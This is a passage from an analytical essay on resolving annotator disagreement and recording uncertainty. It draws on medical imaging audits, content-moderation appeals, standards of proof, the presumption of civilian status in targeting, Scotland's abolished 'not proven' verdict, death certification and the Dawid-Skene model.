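Voting helped with every finding, but discussion added much to voting only for fractures and fluid. Radiologists who had missed a fracture nearly always accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so a project could skip the discussion and mark a fracture as present whenever any radiologist reports one. For fluid, radiologists disagreed about how much counts, and discussion brought the panels closer without making them agree. For nodules, discussion moved the panels slightly further apart, because one panel tended to answer "hedge" where it might have answered "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as "present". On one X-ray, each panel argued about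 a possible collapsed lung and reached consensus, but the two panels came to opposite conclusions.

Duggan and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, and had no more detailed scans to check who was right. Even so, their result is a warning for anyone who convenes a single panel of lawyers. The panel may agree on how serious a threat has to be, and no one could tell from its unanimity that another panel would have chosen a different threshold. The fracture result probably carries over to some legal work, such as when one reviewer finds a sentence about shredding on page nine and the others only have to read that page.

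### What discussion can resolve

Schaekermann and colleagues studied adjudication by discussion with 316 online workers and two labelling tasks. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The second task had written guidelines, and 25 of its 40 sentences had a known answer. Workers labelled alone, then joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

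Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In the statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 77% lower when everyone in a group blamed the definition than when nobody did, and almost 90% lower when everyone blamed taste. Blaming missing context had no such effect, and groups that did so were more likely to reach the correct answer when they agreed. This roughly fits the distinction between disputes caused by errors or missing facts and those caused by vague rules or conflicting values. But workers named the causes after the discussion, so some groups may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

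Groups weren't significantly less likely to resolve disputes about sarcasm, a subjective category, than disputes about where someone had lived, which is better defined. Discussion may therefore help with subjective categories, and it may leave some disputes unresolved even in well-defined ones.

Discussion improved accuracy on the sentences with known answers, but showing workers that others disagreed had no detectable effect. The comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people, and the scores excluded anyone who had answered "irresolvable". *Cicero* (2019) still supports the finding, because its live discussions raised workers' accuracy on the same kind of task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed people general justifications without a real exchange.

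Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because only about half of the groups with a two-to-one split adopted the majority's label. This is weak evidence, because the other half included groups that never agreed. Most of the groups that did reach agreement may still have adopted the majority's label.

Some disagreements are better resolved by giving annotators more information than by having them discuss the item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied disagreement among doctors evaluating AI answers to health questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. If three lawyers disagree about one line of a message thread, for example, it would be sensible to show them the rest of the thread before asking them to discuss it.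 But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would remain.

### Errors that both annotators make

All the procedures except appeals start from a visible disagreement or doubt, so they don't start when two annotators confidently make the same mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a procedure for two advisers and a judge, explicitly assumes that the advisers' answers differ and that one of them is right.

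Adjudicating only disagreements misses more errors when annotators tend to mislabel the same cases. Suppose two annotators label the same posts and each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Now suppose that 100 of the posts are hard, perhaps because they use unfamiliar slang, and each annotator misjudges 60% of them. Each annotator's overall error rate is still 10% if they misjudge about 4.4% of the other 900. Both are then wrong on 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 hard posts and about two easy ones.

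| Per 1,000 posts | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in a hard tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each annotator | 100 | 100 |
| Posts on which they disagree | 180 | 124 |
| Posts on which both are wrong | 10 | 38 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Even if the adjudicator is right every time, 38 wrong labels remain in the project with the hard posts, compared with 10 in the other project. This happens even though its annotators agree more often, 88% of the time instead of 82%, and it sends fewer posts to the adjudicator.

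Adjudication leaves more errors when the adjudicator finds the same posts hard as the original annotators did. If a third annotator of the same kind breaks the ties, 28 labels are wrong when errors are independent and 70 when they are concentrated on the hard posts. On those posts, three annotators get 65 labels wrong, compared with 60 for a single annotator, because the wrong answer is more common there and a majority vote amplifies it.

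The remedy is to have someone with better information or training label a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the agreed label. In a sample of 200, she should find about nine errors if errors are concentrated in the hard posts, and two or three if they are independent. If most of the nine involve slang, the project can send her every post with slang, whether or not the annotators agreed. In this example, she would read only 52 more posts, since the other 48 already reach her as disagreements. About two wrong labels would remain.

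### An audit in Thailand

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a Google classifier on about 25,000 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. They compared its grades with those of local graders, who were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians. When the two grades differed and at least one grade indicated moderate or worse disease, two retina specialists took turns grading the image and revising their grades, with each other's grades and comments in view. If they still disagreed after three attempts each, a senior specialist decided independently.

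The specialists also graded a random 5% of the photographs on which the classifier and the local grader had agreed, and confirmed about 96% of these shared answers. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then estimated what the results would have been if the specialists had reviewed every photograph.

| Share of moderate or worse cases found | Counting agreed answers as correct | Adjusted for the audit |
|---|---|---|
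| Local graders | 73% | 61% |
| Classifier | 97% | 86% |

A 4% error rate had this much effect because serious disease was uncommon. Applied to the thousands of photographs that both the classifier and the local graders had passed, it added many cases to a small total. The adjusted figures are rough because they extrapolate from about 50 overturned answers. Some of those may reflect different thresholds, since the specialists tended to choose the more serious grade in ambiguous cases. After adjustment, the classifier still found far more disease than the local graders, but it missed about one case in seven instead of one in thirty.

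Threats are also rare among a platform's posts, so if annotators all missed the same kind of threat, the platform's figures would be distorted in the same way. The audit would be harder to interpret, because a lawyer who overturns an agreed label may only hold a minority view, whereas a retina specialist who finds an overlooked bleed has corrected a mistake. Auditors of legal labels should therefore record why they disagree.

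*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found uneven labelling practices in the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Of the 167 datasets used to test diagnostic accuracy, 17% had labels from one grader, 26% from two and 25% from three or more. The studies didn't report the number of graders for the remaining third. Some researchers settled disagreements by discussion, some by majority vote, and others by asking a senior clinician.

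Some studies with a single grader re-examined only the cases on which the grader and the product disagreed. This favours the product, because re-examining those cases can change an apparent product error into a success but cannot reveal errors that the product and the grader share.

### Seniority and suggestions

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recorded three sleep technologists who met to settle disputes about recordings of patients' sleep. The group sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert, and jokes about people's grading styles distracted them. The researchers therefore hid names and backgrounds in the online system that 36 experts later used on 4,543 cases. They observed only one small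 group in person, which is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The pressure to agree may be greater in a law firm, where a junior lawyer who has to contradict a partner has more to lose than a sleep technologist.

Anonymity is hard to achieve in a team of four who know each other's writing. A simpler safeguard is to store every annotator's label and reason before the discussion starts. Project staff can then check how often the group settled on the senior member's first answer. Some deference is reasonable, since senior members are often right, but it is more worrying if junior annotators change their labels and cannot give a reason.

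A model's suggestion can also sway an adjudicator. If she sees "threat, 91%" above a post, she may look for reasons to agree. If her ruling then becomes the reference label for testing the same model, that influence inflates the model's score. A project can measure the effect by hiding the suggestion on a random tenth of cases. If she agrees with the model 95% of the time when she sees its answer and 85% when she doesn't, the suggestion raises her agreement by about ten percentage points.

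In June 2026 Meta described a system that classifies the company's data fields so that other software can apply the right privacy rules. A field named "age" might hold a person's age, which needs protection, or how long a computer keeps a temporary file. Fixed rules handle about 85% of requests, and a language model handles the rest.

Meta stores the model's answers as recommendations, separately from the labels that people have reviewed. An answer never becomes a reference label automatically, and if a reviewer changes a label, the old one stays in the record. The company also hides any existing privacy label from the model so that it can't copy the answer. The separation proved useful when a new version seemed to have improved. Engineers had scored it against the same model's earlier labels, and when they scored it against the human-reviewed labels, they found that the apparent gains were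 drift away from the policy.

The system escalates a case to a person for several reasons besides open disagreement:

- The model's confidence, after correction against its record, is too low.
- Three automated judges reach no clear majority, or agree poorly.
- The case may belong to a rare and sensitive category, where a miss would be costly.
- The answer changes when engineers remove a single weak piece of evidence.

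People must also approve any new fixed rule that could reduce protection. Most of these triggers would suit a legal project. For example, a moderator could review every post that might threaten a school, even if all the annotators labelled it harmless.

The judges are the weakest part of the design. All three, which Meta calls independent, are the same language model with different instructions, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The nightly check of a sample of decisions against human-reviewed labels protects better against errors. Meta supports its account mainly with anecdotes and doesn't show how much the human review reduced errors.

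### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user reasons. All but small platforms must also let people appeal free of charge for at least six months. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified independent dispute settlement body, whose decision doesn't bind either side.

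Appeals can catch errors that annotators share, because a complaint triggers a review even when the annotators agree. They are also a good way to get missing facts, since the writer of a post usually knows what it refers to. But they mostly catch errors that hurt someone who notices and has the time to object. If a moderator wrongly clears a threat and the target never sees it, nobody will appeal.

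Platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions, because appealed cases aren't a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 800 of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The error rate for removals is 8%, but the share of appeals that succeed depends on which removals users appeal.

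| | Wrongly removed posts (800) | Rightly removed posts (9,200) | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals with a long form | 160 (20%) | 184 (2%) | 47% |
| Appeals with a short form | 320 (40%) | 920 (10%) | 26% |

The platform's true error rate is 8% in both rows. With the short form, the platform corrects twice as many mistakes, yet the success rate of appeals falls by almost half. A regulator who ranked platforms by that rate would prefer the one with the easier form, even if its moderators judged posts no better. The high success rate of the TREC appeals calls for the same caution.

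A low number of appeals is just as ambiguous, since users may be satisfied, unaware of their rights or tired of the company. To estimate its error rate, a platform has to have someone judge again a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody appealed and those that left a post up.

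## Legal rules for cases that cannot be decided

A platform that hears an appeal has to restore the post or keep it down, even if nobody can establish what the writer meant. Courts have had this problem for much longer. A judge can't leave a murder charge undecided because she is unsure, so the law separates the question of what the decision-maker has found from the question of what should happen if she can't reach a finding. Annotation schemas often merge the two.

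### Burdens and standards of proof

The burden of proof works as a default rule by determining which side loses if the decision-maker remains unsure. In a criminal trial, the burden normally falls on the prosecution. The standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker must be for the side with the burden to win. Most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors can therefore acquit without believing that the accused is innocent, as long as they find that the prosecution has not met this standard.

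A standard of proof works like the threshold on a classifier's score, and the costs of the two possible errors suggest where to set it. Suppose a juror puts the probability of guilt at p. A wrongful conviction does an amount of harm a, and a wrongful acquittal does an amount b. The expected harm is (1 − p) × a if she convicts and p × b if she acquits, so convicting does less harm when

p > a / (a + b)

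| Harm of wrongly finding against the defendant, compared with wrongly finding for them | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal, as in an ordinary claim for money | 50% |
| Three times as great | 75% |
| Ten times as great | 91% |

The last row follows the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Courts generally refuse to express reasonable doubt as a percentage, and the formula does not account for whether the evidence is about the particular case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely not to have paid, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a claim against one picked at random, because they have no evidence about what that person did. An annotator who labels a post a threat mainly because most posts on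 the same forum are threats makes a similar mistake.

### In case of doubt, a civilian

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a default for deciding whether someone is a civilian. Article 50(1) defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups. It then provides that in case of doubt about someone's status, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Soldiers who can't tell whether someone is a civilian must therefore treat that person as one, without having to establish that the person is one.

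The article concerns a person's status, but there can also be doubt about conduct. Everyone may agree that the man on the roof with a telephone is a civilian and still doubt whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting and so has lost his protection. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), a post by the legal scholars Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan on Articles of War, a blog run from the US military academy at West Point, describes a three-way disagreement about such cases. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives civilians the benefit of the doubt about their conduct as well as their status. The experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law on cyber warfare, split on the question. The law professor Michael Schmitt would instead let an attacker presume that a civilian whose conduct is doubtful is taking part.

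States also disagree about how much doubt is enough.

| Source | When the person gets the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | "In case of doubt", with no degree given |
| United Kingdom | Only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the facts reasonably available |
| Norway | Commanders weigh the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking |
| ICRC guidance | Depends on the certainty that soldiers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances |
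| US manual, 2015 to 2023 | No presumption, but no attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds |
| US manual, as revised in 2023 | From the start, unless the available information indicates a military objective |

The Norwegian approach resembles the formula for standards of proof, with a value of b that changes from case to case. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 90%. If the fighter would probably kill many people within the hour, the two harms might be equal, and the threshold would drop to 50%. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) defend something similar in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, arguing that a single fixed level of certainty doesn't match how armed forces choose targets. A flexible threshold makes sense for a commander weighing these consequences, but it makes labels harder to compare. Two annotators with identical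 evidence about two men could label one a civilian and the other a target because the second was standing nearer to a convoy.

The United States never ratified the protocol, and for years its Department of Defense rejected the rule. The department warned in its Law of War Manual that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described the presumption as a legal duty but added that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of the available information.

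In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts criticised the change. They point out that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand, and that the rule applies only once there is doubt. The revised manual makes protection the starting point for everyone, which they think goes further than even the protocol's members have agreed to.

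A database could follow either version. Under the revised manual, every record starts as "civilian" and stays that way until someone enters evidence to the contrary. Under the treaty as Nasu and Watts read it, a record defaults to "civilian" only if someone notices a doubt. The two designs give the same result when an annotator is aware of her doubts, but they differ when nobody has examined the person, or when the annotator feels sure but can't say why. The first design seems safer for a category where a mistake can kill someone, because people who misread a case usually feel sure of their answer.

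The manual still doesn't specify how much evidence overcomes the presumption. In *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, from the same blog series, a military lawyer objects that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers can't usefully advise a commander to apply a presumption without saying what would rebut it. Annotation guidelines that say only "if in doubt, choose civilian" have the same gap. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan find general agreement that soldiers don't need absolute certainty and that a customary rule exists, meaning one that binds even states outside the treaty. They conclude that little else is settled. Nasu and Watts consider even the rule's existence unsettled.

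### Scores on a target list

Software now does part of this classification. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), armed forces have fully integrated AI decision-support systems into current conflicts, mostly for planning, choosing targets and assessing attacks. Revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

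*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains where doubt enters such a system. Membership of an armed group may make someone a lawful target, but software often can't observe membership directly. It relies on proxies, such as frequent changes of telephone or address, each only weakly linked to membership. The system combines many proxies to estimate how likely the person is to be a member, and someone has to decide what estimate is high enough.

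Wolf's main illustration is a disputed 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* about an Israeli system called Lavender. According to the report, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants and proposed those above a cut-off as targets, and a person then checked only that the proposed target was male. Wolf doesn't assume that the army used the system this way.

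A strict cut-off protects civilians but misses fighters. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, 99% of people who show every proxy are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every proxy. In an area with 1,000 fighters, a system that requires every proxy would list 500 of them and about five civilians. If the army relaxed the cut-off, the list might contain 800 fighters, with an overall accuracy of 90%.

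| | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| Relaxed cut-off | 800 | 89 | 90% |
| People added by relaxing it | 300 | 84 | 78% |

A commander who hears that the list is 90% accurate may not realise that only 78% of the newest names are correct. Article 50(1) applies to each person individually, so the accuracy of the whole list is the wrong figure for deciding whether there is doubt about one of them.

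A single score also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. Someone may score 50 because the system has almost no data about him, or because it has a lot and the data conflict. Further surveillance is more likely to help in the first case. Wolf argues that the duty to take all feasible precautions covers the choice of proxies and cut-off as well as the final human check. This implies that an army should at least measure how often its system lists civilians. He also accepts that states may weigh the military disadvantages of a precaution, such as slower operations, against the civilian lives it would save.

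### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish criminal juries could long choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two both acquitted the accused and had the same legal effect, and no statute or standard jury direction defined the difference between them. Choosing "not proven" over "not guilty" therefore recorded something about the jury's view but did not change the outcome.

The Scottish Government commissioned the largest mock-jury study conducted in the UK to find out how the verdict affected jurors. *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019, used 64 juries, each of which watched an hour-long film of a rape or an assault trial. Half the juries had two verdicts available and half had three. The researchers also varied jury size (12 or 15) and whether the jury needed a simple majority or unanimity. The 863 jurors who deliberated gave their individual views before and after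 up to 90 minutes of discussion.

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Juries returning "guilty" | 3 | 4 |
| Juries returning "not guilty" | 24 | 2 |
| Juries returning "not proven" | not available | 24 |
| Juries reaching no verdict | 5 | 2 |
| Jurors favouring "guilty" before discussion | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors favouring "guilty" after discussion | 31% | 22% |

When juries could choose "not proven", they used it for nearly every acquittal. With only 32 juries in each group, the study could detect only a large difference in convictions. The jurors' individual views were more informative. Before discussion, 62% of jurors with two verdicts to choose from favoured "not guilty", compared with 23% of jurors with three, half of whom chose "not proven". The third verdict therefore seems to have taken about 39 percentage points from "not guilty" and 10 from "guilty".

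Those ten points matter to any project adding an "unsure" label. The jury study suggests that even if the project treated every "unsure" as "not a threat", it would get fewer threats than before, because some people who would have picked "threat" would pick "unsure" instead. The study can't show whether this makes the labels better, because the trials had no known correct verdict. Jurors who thought the accused only probably guilty should have acquitted even with two verdicts, so the third may have stopped some of them from applying too low a standard. It may also have let others avoid a conviction they believed was right.

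Another reason for caution is that the researchers made the trials finely balanced on purpose, to get jurors talking about "not proven". In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, only 17% of acquittals were "not proven", though for rape and attempted rape it was 35%. When the researchers analysed the two trials separately, the third verdict had a statistically significant effect after discussion only in the assault trial. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, reports that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland found the study interesting but didn't think it should be the basis for changing the system.

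The jurors also disagreed about what "not proven" meant. Many thought it was for someone who was probably guilty but whose guilt the prosecution hadn't proved, and some wrongly believed that the accused could be tried again. The jurors expected the verdict to carry a stigma. Those who preferred "not guilty" tended to believe that the accused was innocent or that a witness had lied. Having "not proven" as an option made "not guilty" look like a finding of innocence, though the law had never required innocence for a "not guilty" verdict.

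Scotland abolished the "not proven" verdict on 1 January 2026, when *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), part of the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act, came into force. Juries can now return only "guilty" or "not guilty". According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the older verdicts remain available only in jury trials where the court had read out the indictment before that date, and in trials without a jury where the first witness had already been sworn in.

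The Act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten. If fewer than ten favour "guilty", the jury must return "not guilty", whether nine jurors favoured conviction or none did. In the study's 15-person juries that decided by simple majority, 37% of jurors favoured "guilty" after discussion when they had two verdicts, compared with 30% when they had three, so removing the third verdict alone might have led to more convictions. The study didn't test a ten-juror majority, so its results don't show the combined effect of the two changes.

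Some Scottish lawyers wanted jurors to choose only between "proven" and "not proven". In Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of ‘not proven’ verdict*, one proposed that the court then record "guilty" or "not guilty", so that jurors would report on the evidence and the court would apply the default rule. Holyrood's *Majority of legal profession would support move to proven/not proven verdict* describes a survey that found wide support for those two verdicts. Participants agreed more on what "proven" would mean than on the meaning of any existing verdict.

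### Deaths of undetermined manner

Death investigators still have an uncertain class. The standard American death certificate lists six options for the manner of death: natural, accident, suicide, homicide, "pending investigation" and "could not be determined", usually shortened to "undetermined". The last two distinguish cases still under investigation from those the investigation failed to resolve. "Homicide" here means that another person's act caused the death, whether or not it was a crime.

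Guidance from the US National Association of Medical Examiners reserves "undetermined" for cases in which the evidence for one manner of death is no more compelling than the evidence for another. Maryland's medical examiner long classified most fatal drug overdoses as undetermined unless there was clear evidence of intent, whereas most other states recorded similar deaths as accidents. In an invented example of the effect, two offices each investigate 1,000 overdoses, of which 60 are clearly suicides, 640 clearly accidents and 300 unclear.

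| | Suicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that calls unclear cases accidents | 60 | 940 | 0 |
| Office that calls them undetermined | 60 | 640 | 300 |

If a third of the unclear deaths were really suicides, both offices have missed 100 of them. But readers can tell only from the second office's figures that the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 360. A researcher who compared accident rates would wrongly conclude that accidental overdoses were much more common in the first office's area.

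A change in the standard of proof can move deaths between categories in the same way. Coroners in England and Wales used to require proof of suicide to the criminal standard. James Maughan died in prison in 2016, and the jury at his inquest couldn't be sure that he had intended to kill himself, though they thought it more likely than not. The High Court in 2018 and the Supreme Court in 2020 held that "more likely than not" was enough. Under the old standard, a coroner might have recorded an "open" conclusion on the same evidence. Official suicide statistics there have long included deaths of undetermined intent among people aged 15 and over, which protects the total against shifts between "open" and "suicide" but not against shifts from "accident" to "suicide".

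Homicides can also be undercounted. In 2025 Maryland published an audit of 87 deaths during or after restraint, most of them in police custody. Three independent pathologists reviewed each death. In 36 cases that the state's office had classified as undetermined, accidental or natural, all three chose homicide, and two of the three did in another five. An uncertain class can hide deaths that should be given a definite classification, especially if that classification would embarrass someone.

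### Separate fields for the finding and the action

Annotation projects can apply the legal distinction by storing the finding and the action in separate fields, along with the rule that connects them. A drowning with no witnesses and no note appears twice in the examples below because two users need different defaults.

| Case | Finding | Default rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man on the roof | Not enough information about his call | A civilian keeps his protection in case of doubt | Don't attack him |
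| Accused in Scotland | Nine of 15 jurors favour "guilty" | Fewer than ten means "not guilty" | Acquit |
| Drowning, for a life insurer | Undetermined | The insurer has to prove suicide to avoid paying | Pay the claim |
| Drowning, for English statistics | Undetermined | Count undetermined intent with suicides | Add one to the total |
| River letter, for a platform | The guidelines don't cover predictions of harm | If the rule is unclear, leave the post up and warn the target | Leave it up and warn the official |

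If the coroner had stored only the insurer's answer, "not suicide", the statisticians would have miscounted the death, and storing only the statisticians' answer would have cost the family the insurance payout. The separation also makes corrections easier. When the project adds a sentence about predictions of harm to its guidelines, it can retrieve every letter marked "rule unclear" and relabel them without rereading the thousands that were never in doubt.

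The finding should allow a third category for undecided cases, even though the action field should contain only things that somebody can do. The official who has to act might not need that category, because a commander either attacks or doesn't, and a moderator with 500 posts to clear may gain nothing from recording her doubts. But other people use the finding later, including whoever hears an appeal, rewrites the rule or checks how many decisions depended on the default. If 40% of a platform's removals rest on "if in doubt, remove", its managers and users should know that.

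In Scotland, offering the third verdict changed how many jurors favoured "guilty", which supports a stronger version of the objection. A project can reduce this risk by asking two questions in order. The first asks the annotator whether the evidence meets the standard for "threat", yes or no. The second appears only if she answers "no", and asks whether she found that the post wasn't a threat or couldn't tell. She might still learn to expect the second question and answer the first differently, so it is worth comparing annotators who use this form with a group who get only the first question.

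Stigma is harder to avoid. A man whose file reads "civilian by default" may attract more surveillance than one whose file reads "civilian", and an acquitted person has good reason to want no record of nine votes for guilt. A project can restrict who sees such records and delete them once the period for appeals and audits ends. In some criminal cases it may be better never to create them.

The default rule exists partly so that soldiers can act without resolving every doubt, since a patrol under fire can't stop to fill in forms. Time pressure doesn't excuse people who compile a target list days in advance from recording a finding.

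## Recording dissent instead of a single verdict

Separate fields for the finding and the action still leave no place to record disagreement with the finding. Recording dissent keeps the dissenters' labels and reasons too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that many courts already work this way. A majority vote produces one binding ruling, and the judges who lost the vote can record their reasons for later cases.

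### What a useful record holds

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) urges projects to publish each annotator's labels for at least part of the data, with annotator IDs and a description of the annotation process. In her own projects, she has also asked annotators to flag their doubts and explain their labels in their own words. Such a record for the river letter might look like this.

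| | Anna | Beth | Erik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | threat | rule unclear | not a threat |
| Reason | An official would take it as a warning | The guidelines don't cover predictions of harm | He has quoted this song all week |
| Relevant background | Used to work at a housing office | Two years on the project | Trained in free-speech law |
| After the adjudicator ruled "not a threat" | Keeps her label | Accepts the ruling | Agrees |

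The ruling needs its own entry, with its date and the version of the guidelines that applied. Anna's last entry also matters because it shows she heard the other side and still disagreed.

An average is a poor substitute for such a record because a middling mean can come from five middling scores or from a group split between the extremes. HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings of chatbot answers, at first contained only the mean of several annotators' scores, and the individual scores were added later.

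A project should record an annotator's background only if it could plausibly affect the label. In a team of five, "used to work at a housing office" may identify the annotator, so the project should store codes in place of names and restrict who can match codes to names.

### What the Dawid-Skene model does with a dissenter

Many projects collect every label but then use a statistical model to reduce them to one answer per case. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic model in 1979, with medical assessments in mind. It assumes that each case has one true but unknown label and that each annotator has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of missing a real threat and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

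Anyone who knew the true labels could simply count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most likely true labels. The model starts with neither, so it takes the vote shares as provisional probabilities and alternates between two steps:

1. It compares each annotator's labels with the current probabilities to estimate her error rates.
2. It uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each case, so that annotators with low error rates count for more.

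It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five annotators label 100 posts. All five agree that 40 are threats and 40 are harmless. The other 20 predict harm without promising it, as the river letter does. Two annotators read the rule broadly and label all 20 "threat", while the other three read it narrowly and label them all "not".

| | False alarms by the two broad readers | Threats missed by the three narrow readers | Probability that a disputed post is a threat |
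|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40% |
| Round 1 | 23% | 17% | 7% |
| Round 2 | 32% | 4% | 0.03% |
| End | 33% | 0% | 0% |

After two rounds, the model assigns almost all the probability to one answer, even though the annotators split three to two. It also estimates that the broad readers mislabel a third of harmless posts, so it will give less weight to their "threat" labels elsewhere. If the project had hired one more broad reader in place of a narrow one, the model would have assigned just as much probability to the opposite answer.

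The annotators disagree about the rule, so the model is wrong to assume that each disputed post has one true label that some of them missed. It also assumes that annotators err independently, but the two broad readers "err" on exactly the same posts. *The Consensus Trap* calls this a "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a statistical model treats differing views as measurement error.

The model handles careless errors well. If one annotator clicks at random, it will identify her and discount her labels. A legal project can also use the estimated error rates to choose which posts to review, by looking at those where annotators with broad interpretations disagree with the others. If twenty of these posts all predict harm, that suggests a gap in the guidelines about such predictions.

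An annotator's record also helps in judging a single dissent. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies five people's labels for tweets that may contain an argument with an unstated part. One annotator departed from the majority of the others at a rate of 16.5% in one of the two contexts compared and 16.3% in the other, which suggests that this person applied a steady standard of their own. A lone "not a threat" label is a better reason to reopen a case when it comes from someone who almost never dissents than from someone who regularly does.

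### Split votes at Strasbourg

Courts are a good source of expert dissent because judges already record their votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) compiles votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. An applicant may claim that a state violated several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the paper counts each pair of a case and an article separately, for a total of 17,604. The judges split on about 7% of the pairs. In the court's seven-judge chambers, roughly 60% of the divided votes had a single dissenter.

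They sorted the possible causes of a split into those that lie in the case and those that lie in the judge.

| Where the cause lies | Cause | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Uncertain law | Judges can justify more than one reading of the Convention |
| The case | Complex narrative | A long file may frame the facts inconsistently |
| The case | Social and political context | The court has never defined "vulnerable" applicants, for example |
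| The judge | Noise | Slips, which they expect to be rare |
| The judge | Subjectivity | Legal training, home country and values |
| The judge | Change over time | A judge's views or the case law may shift |

The list omits missing evidence on the ground that the court doesn't engage in evidentiary reasoning. The Strasbourg court is therefore a poor model for the case of the man on the roof, whose status depends mainly on facts nobody has.

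Xu and colleagues conclude that the social and political context explains split votes better than uncertain law does, but their evidence is thin. They measured division by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for six to one and 0.68 for four to three. Divided votes averaged 0.51 when the case was against a country with a strong democratic reputation and 0.48 otherwise, a tiny gap. The gap for vulnerable applicants was larger, at 0.62 against 0.50. However, the published test statistic of −1.89 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 printed beside it, so this result may not be statistically significant. They used the court's own list of "key cases" as a proxy for uncertain law, and they concede that the court may prefer to list cases on which its judges agreed.

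Earlier research they cite shows that when the court finds a violation, the judge from the country concerned dissents more often than the others. This is a better example of why background matters, because a reader who knows where a lone dissenter comes from can take that into account.

They also trained LegalBERT, a small language model pretrained on legal texts, to predict violations. On the 112 split pairs in the test set, its probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who voted for one by 41 percentage points on average. Training it on the vote shares themselves barely helped. Predicting 50% every time would probably have come closer, since even a six-to-one vote is only 36 points from 50%. Split cases were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but how hard they were had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had split.

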